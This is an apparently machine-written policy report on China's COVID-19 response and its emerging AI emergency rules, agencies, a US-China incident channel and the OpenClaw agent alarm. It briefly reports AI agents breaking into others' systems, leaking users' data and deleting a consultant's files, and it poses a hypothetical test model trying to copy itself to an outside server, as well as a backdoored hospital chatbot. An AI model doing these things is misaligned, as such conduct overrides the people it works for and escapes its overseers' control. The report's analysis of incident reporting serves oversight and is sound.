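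Experts disagree about the six-day delay. About 3,000 people caught the virus in that time, according to the Associated Press, which obtained the memo. Zuo-Feng Zhang, an epidemiologist in Los Angeles, said that acting six days earlier might have saved Wuhan's hospitals from collapse. Ray Yip, who once ran the China office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the delay "not an unreasonable" one, because officials were doing the right things even if they weren't saying them. His defence applies to the hospitals, which received instructions, but not to the 40,000 households in Wuhan that held a communal banquet on 18 January.

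Later evidence has helped both sides a little. The 2022 account of the Vision Medicals researcher makes it harder to argue that nobody could have recognised the danger in December. The leaked influenza figures make it easier to see how busy hospitals might have missed it. The National Review reports that Gao Fu has told state television he "never, ever" publicly denied human transmission and already suspected it when he visited Wuhan in mid-January. The government has done little to explain what went wrong with its system for monitoring unexplained pneumonia. Echowall points out that the State Council's official account of the epidemic, published in June 2020, never mentions this monitoring.

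### The cost of the delay

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known estimate of what an earlier response would have achieved. The paper simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities from 1 December 2019. In each city, the model moved people day by day through four groups: those who could catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who were infectious, and those who had recovered or been isolated. Location data from users of the search company Baidu showed how many people travelled between cities and how much they moved within them.

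The team first simulated the outbreak as it happened and estimated about 114,000 cases in mainland China by 29 February. They then reran the model with the same measures (travel restrictions, isolation of patients and less social contact) starting earlier. The ranges below cover the middle half of the simulated results. The last column applies the central percentage to the 114,000 cases.

| Measures start earlier by | Reduction in cases | Range | Cities affected (308 in the baseline) | Approximate cases left |
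|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 66% | 50–82% | 192 | 39,000 |
| Two weeks | 86% | 81–90% | 130 | 16,000 |
| Three weeks | 95% | 93–97% | 61 | 5,700 |

Acting earlier would have prevented so many cases because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Each week of delay multiplied the final number of cases by 2.5 to 3. Zhong's team estimated that locking down Wuhan five days earlier would have halved infections, which roughly matches that growth rate.

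Lai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They based the model on patients with symptoms from the early weeks in Wuhan, so it probably misses many mild infections. It also assumes that the virus behaved much the same in other cities. Phone data leave out most children. The weather may also have contributed to the fall in cases.

The percentages also measure the effect of starting the whole national campaign earlier, not just telling the truth earlier. Wuhan closed its transport links on 23 January, so starting three weeks earlier would have meant closing them on 2 January, when the city had announced 27 cases and no deaths. Few governments would have sealed off a city of 11 million on that evidence, even if every hospital had reported honestly. A start one week earlier is more realistic because it falls on 16 January, two days after Ma told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic.

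## COVID-19 after 20 January 2020: central command, dismissals and mobilisation

Once the leadership accepted that the virus was spreading between people, it closed Wuhan and built a national chain of command within five days. The campaign that followed ended the city's outbreak by April. The controls it introduced lasted until December 2022, long after they had stopped working well.

### Who took charge

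At the 20 January meeting where it heard Zhong Nanshan's group, the State Council created a joint prevention and control mechanism, a task force of 32 departments under Vice-premier Sun Chunlan. It also listed the disease in Class B of the infectious-disease law but ordered the controls used for Class A diseases, plague and cholera. These controls let officials isolate people by force.

Li Lanjuan, an expert in Zhong's group, had advised that nobody should enter or leave Wuhan. Sun arrived on 22 January with orders in Xi's name to close the city. At about two the next morning, Wuhan announced that its airports and railway stations would shut at ten that morning. The mayor thought about five million people had left by then, many of them for the Spring Festival. *Politics of China's Crisis Management Against COVID-19* (Chen, 2020) notes that about 270,000 rail passengers left Wuhan on the first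 day of the festival, four times as many as in 2003. Four provinces had confirmed cases on 20 January, and 30 of the 31 had them by the 24th.

Every province declared a Level I health emergency, the highest grade, between 23 and 29 January. Level I puts the State Council in charge of the response. Chen considers the declarations late because the national plan requires Level I as soon as a SARS-like virus starts to spread.

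On 25 January, the first day of the Chinese New Year, the Politburo Standing Committee set up a leading group under Premier Li Keqiang and decided to send a central guidance group to Hubei. The guidance group, also led by Sun, arrived two days later. According to Swaine, one of its tasks was to make Hubei carry out central orders. Hubei's party secretary and governor ran a local headquarters under it.

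The leading group was much more senior than the one the State Council had set up for SARS:

| | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 April | 25 January |
| Days after the first known case | 158 | 48 |
| Days after the top leaders' decisive meeting or order | 6 | 5 |
| Head | Vice-premier Wu Yi | Premier Li Keqiang |
| Directly under | State Council | Politburo Standing Committee |
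| Membership | Larger, lower party rank | Nine people, all from the Central Committee or above |

The national command was therefore set up 110 days sooner after the first known case than in 2003. Almost all of the difference arose because the leaders were convinced sooner. Once convinced, they took about as long to set it up as Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had.

Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's New Leading Small Group for Countering the Coronavirus Epidemic* lists all nine members of the group. Besides Li and Sun, they included the party's two most senior propaganda officials, the ministers of police and foreign affairs, and the party secretary of Beijing. Nobody came from Hubei, the health commission or the army. Swaine isn't surprised by the lack of health officials, since they already sat in the joint mechanism, but he finds the army's absence a little odd given how many of its doctors went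 to Wuhan.

The group seems to have done more than public relations, although its membership led the Jamestown Foundation to suspect in February 2020 that this was its main purpose. The joint mechanism's working groups reported to it, according to China Daily's *Li Keqiang Chairs Meeting of Central Leading Group*, and Li had chaired more than 30 of its meetings by early June. In April the group issued the national guidelines for going back to work. This evidence comes from official accounts, which don't show how much the group decided for itself.

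### The dismissals in Hubei

On 24 January the State Council asked the public to send in evidence of officials concealing the epidemic. Three days later Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, admitted in a television interview that the city had not released information in time, but said the law had limited what he could disclose. His defence put part of the blame on Beijing. It was plausible, since local governments had needed higher authorisation to announce an epidemic in 2003 as well.

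By early February the central authorities were removing or punishing hundreds of officials. A deputy head of the Hubei Red Cross lost his post on 4 February over the handling of donated supplies, and the two leaders of the provincial health commission lost theirs about a week later. The pace quickened after Li Wenliang died on 7 February and many people blamed local officials for silencing him. On 13 February the party removed its secretaries in Hubei and Wuhan, Jiang Chaoliang and Ma Guoqiang.

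Chen points out that the leadership had dismissed a mayor and a minister over SARS, but in 2020 it dismissed the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, who have the final say in local affairs. Ying Yong, the mayor of Shanghai and an ally of Xi, took over Hubei, and Wang Zhonglin came from Jinan to run Wuhan. Both had worked in the police, courts or prosecution service. Chen Yixin, a senior official from the party's law-enforcement commission, was already in Wuhan as Sun's deputy. The leadership wanted replacements who could make officials obey, as it had in 2003, but it now also wanted people who knew how to keep a population indoors.

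Hubei changed its criteria for a confirmed case at about the same time. Doctors could now confirm cases from symptoms, without a positive laboratory test, and the number of new cases reported each day rose about tenfold. Swaine thinks the dismissals may have led to the change. Beijing's count also jumped during SARS in 2003, on the day the leadership sacked the city's mayor. A new party secretary has good reason to report the backlog of cases immediately, while people still blame his predecessor for it.

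Swaine found no central official who had been punished by mid-2020, although the National Health Commission had repeated Wuhan's assurances. No such case has become public since. Ma Xiaowei, who gave the confidential warning of 14 January, remained head of the commission until 2024. Sun retired in 2023 at the end of her term. The party announced investigations of Zhou in 2023 and Jiang Chaoliang in 2025, but for unspecified violations of discipline and law, and neither announcement mentioned the epidemic. Like the corruption cases that followed the Tianjin explosion, these investigations should not be counted as penalties for the disaster.

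### Xi Jinping's place in the story

Xi kept a low public profile in the first weeks of the campaign. He had visited Myanmar and Yunnan province between 17 and 20 January, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. On the day Wuhan closed, he gave a New Year speech in Beijing that did not mention the virus. Li went to Wuhan on 27 January, and Sun made five trips there by 9 February. Xi told the head of the WHO on 28 January that he was "personally commanding" the response, but he did not make a public visit connected with it until 10 February, in Beijing.

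He may have been avoiding infection. The Jamestown Foundation also suggests that Li and Sun, who owed their careers to Hu Jintao rather than Xi, were expendable if the public turned on the central government. It admits this is speculation.

The presentation changed abruptly on 15 February, two days after the Hubei dismissals, when the party's main journal published Xi's speech of 3 February to the Standing Committee, which includes his claim about 7 January. The Japan Times (2020) called the publication an apparent effort to calm public anger. In the official English version, Qiushi's *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020), Xi adds that on 22 January he "categorically requested" that Hubei stop people leaving. He also says that all the leadership's judgments about the epidemic had been accurate, and threatens to punish officials who fail to act on them.

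Swaine doubts that Xi gave firm instructions on 7 January, because health officials went on playing down the disease for almost two weeks afterwards. He thinks the party may have invented the instructions in February, or Xi may have mentioned the virus only in passing. The second seems more likely, because it doesn't require seven Standing Committee members to go along with an invention. By June, the State Council Information Office's *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), the government's official history of the epidemic, had included the instructions in its chronology and said that Xi took full command "from the very beginning".

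The speech was a risky way to defend Xi, because if he had been in charge since 7 January, he shared responsibility for the two weeks of silence that followed. The speech also made the campaign his own policy, so nobody below him could later call it a mistake.

### The mobilisation in numbers

From 24 January, the rest of the country and the armed forces sent 346 medical teams with 42,600 medical workers to Hubei. Nineteen provinces each took responsibility for one or more of the 16 Hubei cities and districts outside Wuhan. China Daily's *Highlights from white paper on China's fight against COVID-19* counts more than 4,000 army medical staff among those sent. A newspaper report that Swaine cites puts the number of military personnel at more than 10,000, which probably includes transport and supply troops.

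Builders put up two emergency hospitals for severe cases in Wuhan, with 1,000 and 1,600 beds, in less than two weeks each. They copied the hospital that Beijing had built at Xiaotangshan for SARS, and the army ran the first of the two. Patients with mild symptoms had been going home and infecting their families. From 5 February the city moved them into 16 temporary centres in converted stadiums and exhibition halls, with some 14,000 beds in total, according to Xinhua's *Temporary treatment centers a major innovative solution in China's fight against COVID-19* (2020).

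Officials and volunteers checked all of Wuhan's 4.21 million households twice to find those patients. Hubei's testing capacity rose from 300 samples a day when the epidemic began to more than 50,000 by mid-April, and the wait for a result fell from two days to between four and six hours.

Money was available almost immediately. Governments had set aside 11.11 billion yuan for epidemic control by 26 January, and the central bank soon offered 300 billion yuan in cheap funds for loans to companies making urgently needed goods. Medical supplies took longer. On 29 January the State Council took over the allocation of important medical goods and told local agencies not to interfere. Swaine says the takeover caused bottlenecks and shortages. According to the government's own history, Hubei had enough high-grade masks by 5 February and enough protective suits by 11 February, so its hospitals were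 short of both for at least the first two weeks.

The restrictions confined about 60 million people in Hubei and lasted 76 days in Wuhan. Some local governments went further than they had been asked to. Wuxue, a small city in Hubei, announced on 15 February that it would take anyone found walking in the street, except epidemic-control workers, to a stadium for "study sessions". As in 2003, officials were unlikely to lose their posts for being too strict.

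### Results by April 2020

China reported its first day without a new domestic case on 18 March. Wuhan reopened on 8 April, its hospitals discharged their last COVID-19 patient on 26 April, and the guidance group returned to Beijing the next day. By the end of May, the official totals for the mainland were 83,017 cases and 4,634 deaths.

Those totals are too low. On 17 April Wuhan added 1,290 deaths to its count, raising the death toll by half to 3,869, but it added only 325 cases. Later that year the national disease-control centre announced that 4.43% of a sample of Wuhan residents had antibodies to the virus. In a city of 11 million, that implies nearly half a million infections, about ten times the official number of cases. Many of those infected had mild symptoms or none, so concealment need not explain most of the gap.

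The end of the outbreak is much better established than its size. Doctors sent from other provinces went home, Wuhan reopened, and hospitals did not fill up again, which no government could have faked for long. In the model by Lai and colleagues, which also estimated the effect of the delay, finding and isolating patients did more to contain the outbreak than the travel restrictions, although the measures worked best together. The closure of Wuhan, the most famous part of the campaign, may therefore not have been the most effective.

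### Zero-COVID

China then tried to stop every new outbreak with mass testing, compulsory quarantine and local lockdowns, a policy known as zero-COVID. For almost two years it succeeded by most measures. China's official death toll rose by two between the end of May 2020 and the end of 2021, while the United States recorded more than 700,000 deaths. The difference was enormous even if the Chinese figure was badly incomplete. Most Chinese people lived fairly normally for most of that time, and the economy grew in 2020 while other large economies shrank.

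The policy depended on health codes, which several cities introduced in February 2020. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on test results, travel and contacts. When Hubei lifted its travel restrictions on 25 March, its residents outside Wuhan needed a green code to leave the province. People later had to scan their codes to enter shops, offices and trains. Someone with a red code could hardly go anywhere and might have to quarantine.

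In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, gave red health codes to 1,317 bank depositors, the city's discipline inspectors later confirmed. Several small banks in the province had frozen their customers' deposits that spring, and depositors were travelling to Zhengzhou to protest. Many found on arrival that their codes had turned red although they were in good health, and so did some who had not left home. The inspectors punished five people, the most senior of whom was a deputy head of the city party's law-enforcement commission who also worked in the city's COVID-19 headquarters.

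The inspectors acted within about ten days of the first complaints, after a national outcry that even state media joined, so the misuse of emergency powers had some limit. But the depositors discovered the abuse only because so many of them were in the same chat groups and could compare their codes. An official who turned a single critic's code red would have been much harder to catch.

By then the Omicron variant, which spreads much faster than the original virus, had made the policy a far greater burden. On 26 March 2022 a member of Shanghai's expert team said that the city could not lock down because it mattered too much to the national and world economies. The lockdown began two days later. Each half of the city was meant to close for about four days, but most of the 25 million residents were confined until 1 June, and many were short of food in the first weeks. Sun, who had also gone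 to Wuhan during its outbreak, arrived in Shanghai on 2 April and demanded stricter enforcement.

Despite this, Shanghai's party secretary, Li Qiang, joined the Standing Committee that October as its second-ranking member and became premier the following March. Jiang Chaoliang had been dismissed as Hubei's party secretary after letting an epidemic spread. Li had also let one spread at first, but he was close to Xi and ended it by carrying out Xi's policy.

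### The exit

On 11 November 2022 the government shortened quarantines and told local officials to stop adding restrictions of their own. Cases were rising quickly, and many cities tightened their controls anyway. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, in the far west, killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the fire engines, but local officials denied this. Over the next few days people protested in Urumqi, Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, many of them holding blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

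On 7 December 2022 the government let people with mild infections stay at home and ended most testing and health-code checks. On 8 January 2023 it reopened the borders and stopped applying Class A controls to COVID-19, reversing the State Council's decision of 20 January 2020.

The virus infected most of the population within weeks. At first officials counted a death only if the virus had caused respiratory failure, and they reported only a few dozen deaths in December. On 14 January they announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals since 8 December. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. They extrapolated from obituaries at three Chinese universities and from internet searches, so their range is wide, from about 0.7 million to 4.4 million, but even the low end is more than ten times the hospital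 figure.

The emergency powers mostly ended with the policy. Cities shut down their health-code apps or removed the tracking, and Wuxi, near Shanghai, publicly destroyed a billion records of personal data. The lasting changes were more conventional. In 2021 the government had created a national disease-control administration with powers over local authorities, which partly addressed Zhong's complaint that the old centre was only a technical department. A revised infectious-disease law followed in 2025.

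### Why the policy was so hard to revise

China had a respectable medical case for keeping zero-COVID into 2022. Few Chinese people had immunity from earlier infection, hospitals had relatively few intensive-care beds, and only about half of people over 80 had received two doses of vaccine when Omicron reached Shanghai. Hong Kong, where many old people were also unvaccinated, had just recorded one of the highest COVID death rates in the world.

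This explains why the government waited, but not why so few old people were fully vaccinated in the meantime. By late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Local governments had spent heavily on testing, and the policy's success had given old people little reason to hurry. If the government had kept the controls to protect the old, it would have vaccinated them before reopening and probably would not have reopened in midwinter.

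Officials' incentives explain more. An outbreak was visible within days, and officials were held responsible for it. In December 2021, for example, the authorities punished 26 officials in Xi'an for failing to stop one. The harm done by excessive controls, such as a lost business or a patient turned away from hospital, was spread across many people and rarely had consequences for a party secretary. Beijing could tell local officials to relax controls, as it did on 11 November 2022, but they had good reason to doubt the instruction as long as they could still be punished for outbreaks.

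The top leaders had also made the policy hard to discuss. On 5 May 2022, during the Shanghai lockdown, the Standing Committee promised to fight all words and acts that distorted, doubted or denied it. When the head of the WHO called zero-COVID unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Officials with the same doubts almost certainly noticed the warning. Xi would also seek a third term at the party congress in October, and the victory of 2020 was one of his main achievements.

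It is less clear what finally changed his mind. The protests came less than two weeks before the exit, which suggests they mattered. But by then China was also reporting close to 40,000 infections a day, its highest count of the pandemic, and the controls were failing in several large cities at once. The leadership may have given up a policy that was already collapsing. Party leaders never said the policy had gone on too long. In February 2023 the Standing Committee declared a "decisive victory" over the epidemic and called China's record a miracle in human history.

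## China's rules for AI emergencies and who would take charge

China created its direct reporting system and general emergency law only after SARS showed the need for them, but it began preparing for AI emergencies before a disaster. Since early 2025, the party-state has issued a series of plans, rules and technical guides that touch on AI emergencies, though China has no comprehensive AI law. Few of these documents are binding on companies, and the newest, from October 2026, doesn't specify which agencies would run the response. TC260, in the table, is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

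| Document | Date | Who must follow it | What it adds on AI emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Companies offering AI services to the public | Registration and a security assessment before release |
| National emergency plan | February 2025 | Officials | AI security on a list of dangers to monitor |
| Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo | April 2025 | Officials, politically | A call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
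| TC260 emergency guide | September 2025 | Nobody (voluntary) | Ten incident types, four levels of severity |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Companies and officials | Language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight |
| Incident reporting measures | In force November 2025 | Anyone operating a network in China | Deadlines of one to four hours |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | March 2026 | Officials | Xi's three systems again |
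| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Nobody (voluntary) | An updated list of risks and recommended safeguards |
| Party and government guidelines | October 2026 | Officials | Xi's three systems again |

### Instructions to officials

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". But the plan's definitions of its four kinds of emergency, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), do not name AI. The closest entries are network-security, data-security and information-security incidents, which the plan classifies as accidents.

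Officials would therefore have to classify an AI incident by its effects. If an AI system shut down a power station, the incident would count as an accident. If it helped someone release a toxin, the incident might count as a public health event, a terrorist crime or both. The plan recognises that emergencies overlap and tells officials to analyse each case individually, but the initial classification would probably determine which ministry heard about the incident first.

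Zhang and colleagues take the mention of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That is weak evidence, since AI is only one item in a list, and their paper argues for new rules against such catastrophes. Xi gave better evidence on 25 April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" in AI. But Xinhua's report of the session opens with self-reliance and practical applications, then turns to China's weaknesses in basic theory and core technology.

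Such remarks spread quickly through the party, though they are not law. 陕西师范大学附属中学 (2025), a secondary school in Xi'an, opened its party committee's next newsletter with Xinhua's report. In March 2026 the five-year plan repeated the three systems almost word for word. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) points out that the only concrete dangers in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

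The party leadership and the State Council used the formula again in October 2026, in guidelines with 19 measures for science and industry. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that the guidelines set a direction and that the agencies would have to work out standards, enforcement and companies' responsibilities. Eighteen months after Xi's speech, the leadership had not said publicly who would operate the systems he asked for.

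### Rules for companies

The binding rules are older and narrower. Under the 2023 measures, companies whose AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. The amended Cybersecurity Law adds general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

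The voluntary documents go much further. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, publish the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI since its early versions. The authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the new version updates the classification of risks and recommends safeguards. On 15 September, a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger measures to stop AI "getting out of control".

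In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged to test their models before release and throughout their use. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed that developers add safeguards when a model approaches a "yellow line" of dangerous ability, and consider halting its development or release if it crosses a "red line". Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's official rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

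The TC260 guide is the closest thing China has to an emergency manual for AI. It follows the four phases of the emergency law and advises companies that offer generative AI to form a response team, train it and hold drills. It also suggests keeping keyword libraries, which help catch forbidden text but would do little to stop an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) from breaking into a network.

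The reporting measures apply to cybersecurity incidents in general and took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and everyone else within four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) says these deadlines apply to the more serious incidents and ranks the requirements among the strictest in the world.

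Companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents face penalties. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the measures create no new basic duties because the obligation to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data security and personal information. The size of a fine would therefore presumably depend on which of those laws the company broke.

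### Grading and reporting one incident

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot that books appointments for 40 hospitals. At 09:00 on a Monday, its engineers discover that an intruder has planted a backdoor in the model. The chatbot has been cancelling appointments and sending patients' records to a server abroad, but nobody has died.

The company first has to classify the incident. The guide covers tampering with models and planting backdoors in them, and data leaks are also among its ten types, so the case clearly falls within it.

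It then has to grade the incident. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists three factors that determine severity:

- The importance of the service and data: high, because hospitals depend on the chatbot and medical records are sensitive.
- The business losses: probably modest, at least on the first morning.
- The harm to society: considerable, since thousands of patients may miss treatment.

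Level 3 looks about right for this incident. Digital Policy Alert's *China* explains that the guide calls for immediate reporting at "Level 3 and above" and routine reporting below that. Chinese emergency scales usually make Level 1 the worst, so all but the mildest incidents probably need an immediate report. A manager who wanted to avoid making an immediate report could still point to the small losses and argue for Level 4.

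The guide is voluntary, so the legal duty to report comes from the 2025 measures. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and applications, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. DLA Piper (2025) lists cyberattacks, software defects and human factors among the possible causes, and the backdoor clearly qualifies. If the incident is serious enough for the deadlines to apply, the company has until 13:00 to report it. A hospital whose booking system counts as critical infrastructure would have only until 10:00 if it found out at the same time. Meanwhile, the company should activate its response plan, investigate, remove the backdoor and test the service before restoring it.

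The incident report goes to local regulators, according to Stratfor's *China* (2025). Local officials are therefore among the first to hear of a problem, as county officials are with workplace accidents. The direct reporting system for infectious diseases was meant to avoid this. Regulators in Hangzhou might well pass the news on within minutes, but they would have some of the same reasons to hesitate as the officials in Wuhan had.

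The company might instead be testing a model that isn't yet public when the model tries to copy itself to an outside server and a safeguard blocks it. The reporting measures don't obviously apply, because the incident harmed no network or data. The TC260 guide was written for services, and this model isn't one yet. The company could probably keep the incident to itself without breaking either set of rules, even though it might be the most important warning any Chinese developer had seen.

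Western rules allow more time for reporting. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and in China that assurance would help more than a shorter deadline. China's 2007 accident regulation already required a firm's head to report within one hour, yet Jingcheng Mining hid deaths for 16 years.

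It is hard to know how well AI companies comply. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has said that AI incidents in China may go unreported, according to VOA. VOA also cites a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models released since 2021. This figure doesn't show how many models they tested privately or what they told the government.

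### Who could lead the response

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most likely first responder. It regulates public AI services and wrote the incident reporting measures. China's 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents also has it coordinate the response, while the industry and public security ministries handle their own fields. The CAC is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi heads, so it can appeal to an authority that no ministry can ignore. Its weakness is that much of its experience is in controlling what people read. After the Tianjin explosion it closed or suspended hundreds of social media accounts, and in an AI emergency it could be handling both the incident and the censorship.

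The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the telecoms and software industries, so it would be closely involved if an AI system damaged phone networks or factories. Its minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people". One of his predecessors, Miao Wei, called in the *People's Daily* that month for an AI emergency mechanism involving several departments, with regular drills. China probably didn't have a working mechanism of this kind, since a former industry minister was still calling for one. The agencies can already issue alerts, as CNCERT did in 2026 over an AI agent called OpenClaw, but issuing an alert doesn't put anyone in charge of the response.

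The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has recently shown more interest in AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes an article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control these risks. He wrote that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's political security. He also warned that AI made it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software.

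Chen Yixin helped run China's COVID-19 response in 2020 as a deputy head of the central guidance group in Wuhan. He would be an obvious choice for a similar team after an AI incident, especially if the leaders suspected a foreign attack. His ministry's involvement would make it much harder for anyone outside the government to learn what had happened. His article appeared in a magazine published by the CAC, so the two agencies are at least willing to appear in the same publication.

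The State Council has the clearest legal claim to lead in the most serious cases. The emergency law puts it in charge under the premier, and the national plan covers how both the State Council and the party's Central Committee respond to particularly major emergencies. The Ministry of Emergency Management would normally respond first to a fatal industrial accident.

A serious incident would almost certainly need a leading group, as SARS and COVID-19 did, but no public document names its head or specifies when China's leaders should form it. They formed the COVID-19 group within five days of accepting the danger. That was quick for an epidemic, but an AI agent spreading through computer networks could do most of its damage in five days.

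### The incident channel with the United States

In September 2026, after three days of talks in Washington, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help Beijing learn of an incident that a foreign government might notice first. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI.

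The agreement came after AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government health portal. If American agents got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing could not easily tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help with this problem.

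Neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that the governments notify each other whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A break-in like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China, but it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would produce more false alarms but would also give the two governments practice before a crisis.

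Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. China partly does, but the blocked escape in the second example could go unreported, and Beijing then couldn't warn Washington. US reporting requirements also have a gap. A task force that Trump set up in October 2026 has 120 days to assess AI risks and recommend what the federal government should do, and it is expected to look at incident reporting.

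Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving their own AI models. Two days before Trump and Xi met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

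The meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not settle these questions. In its account, China called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, which is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. The newspaper may have chosen more cautious words, but there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

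Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen produced one new statement, on military AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi calls for joint work to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

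Even a simple channel could matter to Beijing, because a warning from Washington would not have to pass through a Chinese company or a local regulator. New Zealand's message about Sanlu's milk in 2008 and news of Thailand's first COVID-19 case in 2020 both bypassed local officials. But foreigners could see the milk company's test results and the sick traveller, whereas they would be much less likely to see a model misbehaving inside a Chinese laboratory.

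## The first AI alarms: OpenClaw and an Alibaba-linked agent

Since the end of 2025, China has had several small alarms involving AI itself. The best known concern OpenClaw, a foreign AI agent that spread through the country in early 2026, and ROME, an experimental agent whose developers have links to the technology company Alibaba. Both are direct but weak evidence of how the authorities handle trouble with AI. Neither is known to have killed anyone, and no senior official stood to lose a post over them, so officials had much less reason to conceal them than they had to conceal the outbreaks in Beijing in 2003 and Wuhan in 2019.

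### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, free software written by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, lets an AI model operate a person's computer. It can clear out an inbox, manage a calendar or check the user in for a flight. Chinese users nicknamed it the lobster and called installing it "raising lobsters". Hundreds of people queued outside a shop in Shenzhen for help installing it at the height of the craze, according to The Star's *China's OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi's approach to regulate AI*. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies quickly released tools that worked with it.

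The software needs broad access to the computer it runs on, and complaints soon followed. According to The Wire China, some users reported that their agents had given personal data or company financial information to strangers. A consultant in Shanghai asked Tencent's version to sort his files into two folders, and it permanently deleted dozens of them, including reports he had written for clients.

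Officials responded within weeks, though not all in the same direction:

| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-March | Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei | Announced large subsidies for start-ups building on OpenClaw |
| By 11 March | Central authorities | Warned government agencies, state firms and the largest banks not to install it on office computers |
| 11 March | A research institute under the industry ministry | Announced trials of how trustworthy such agents are, and work on standards |
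| 12 March | CNCERT | Published a list of hazards and precautions |
| Week of 16 March | Ministry of State Security | Warned that criminals could hijack agents for fraud and disinformation |
| 23 March | Cyberspace authorities | Published advice for individuals, companies and cloud providers |
| 8 May | CAC and two other central bodies | Issued a policy framework for AI agents |
| July | Wuhan | Published draft measures to support agents |

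The notices to state bodies were the strongest of the March measures, but they are not public. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) cites unnamed people who described them as warnings. Some recipients also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed the software, so that it could be checked and possibly removed. The Wire China calls the notices a ban, and they may have worked as one in practice.

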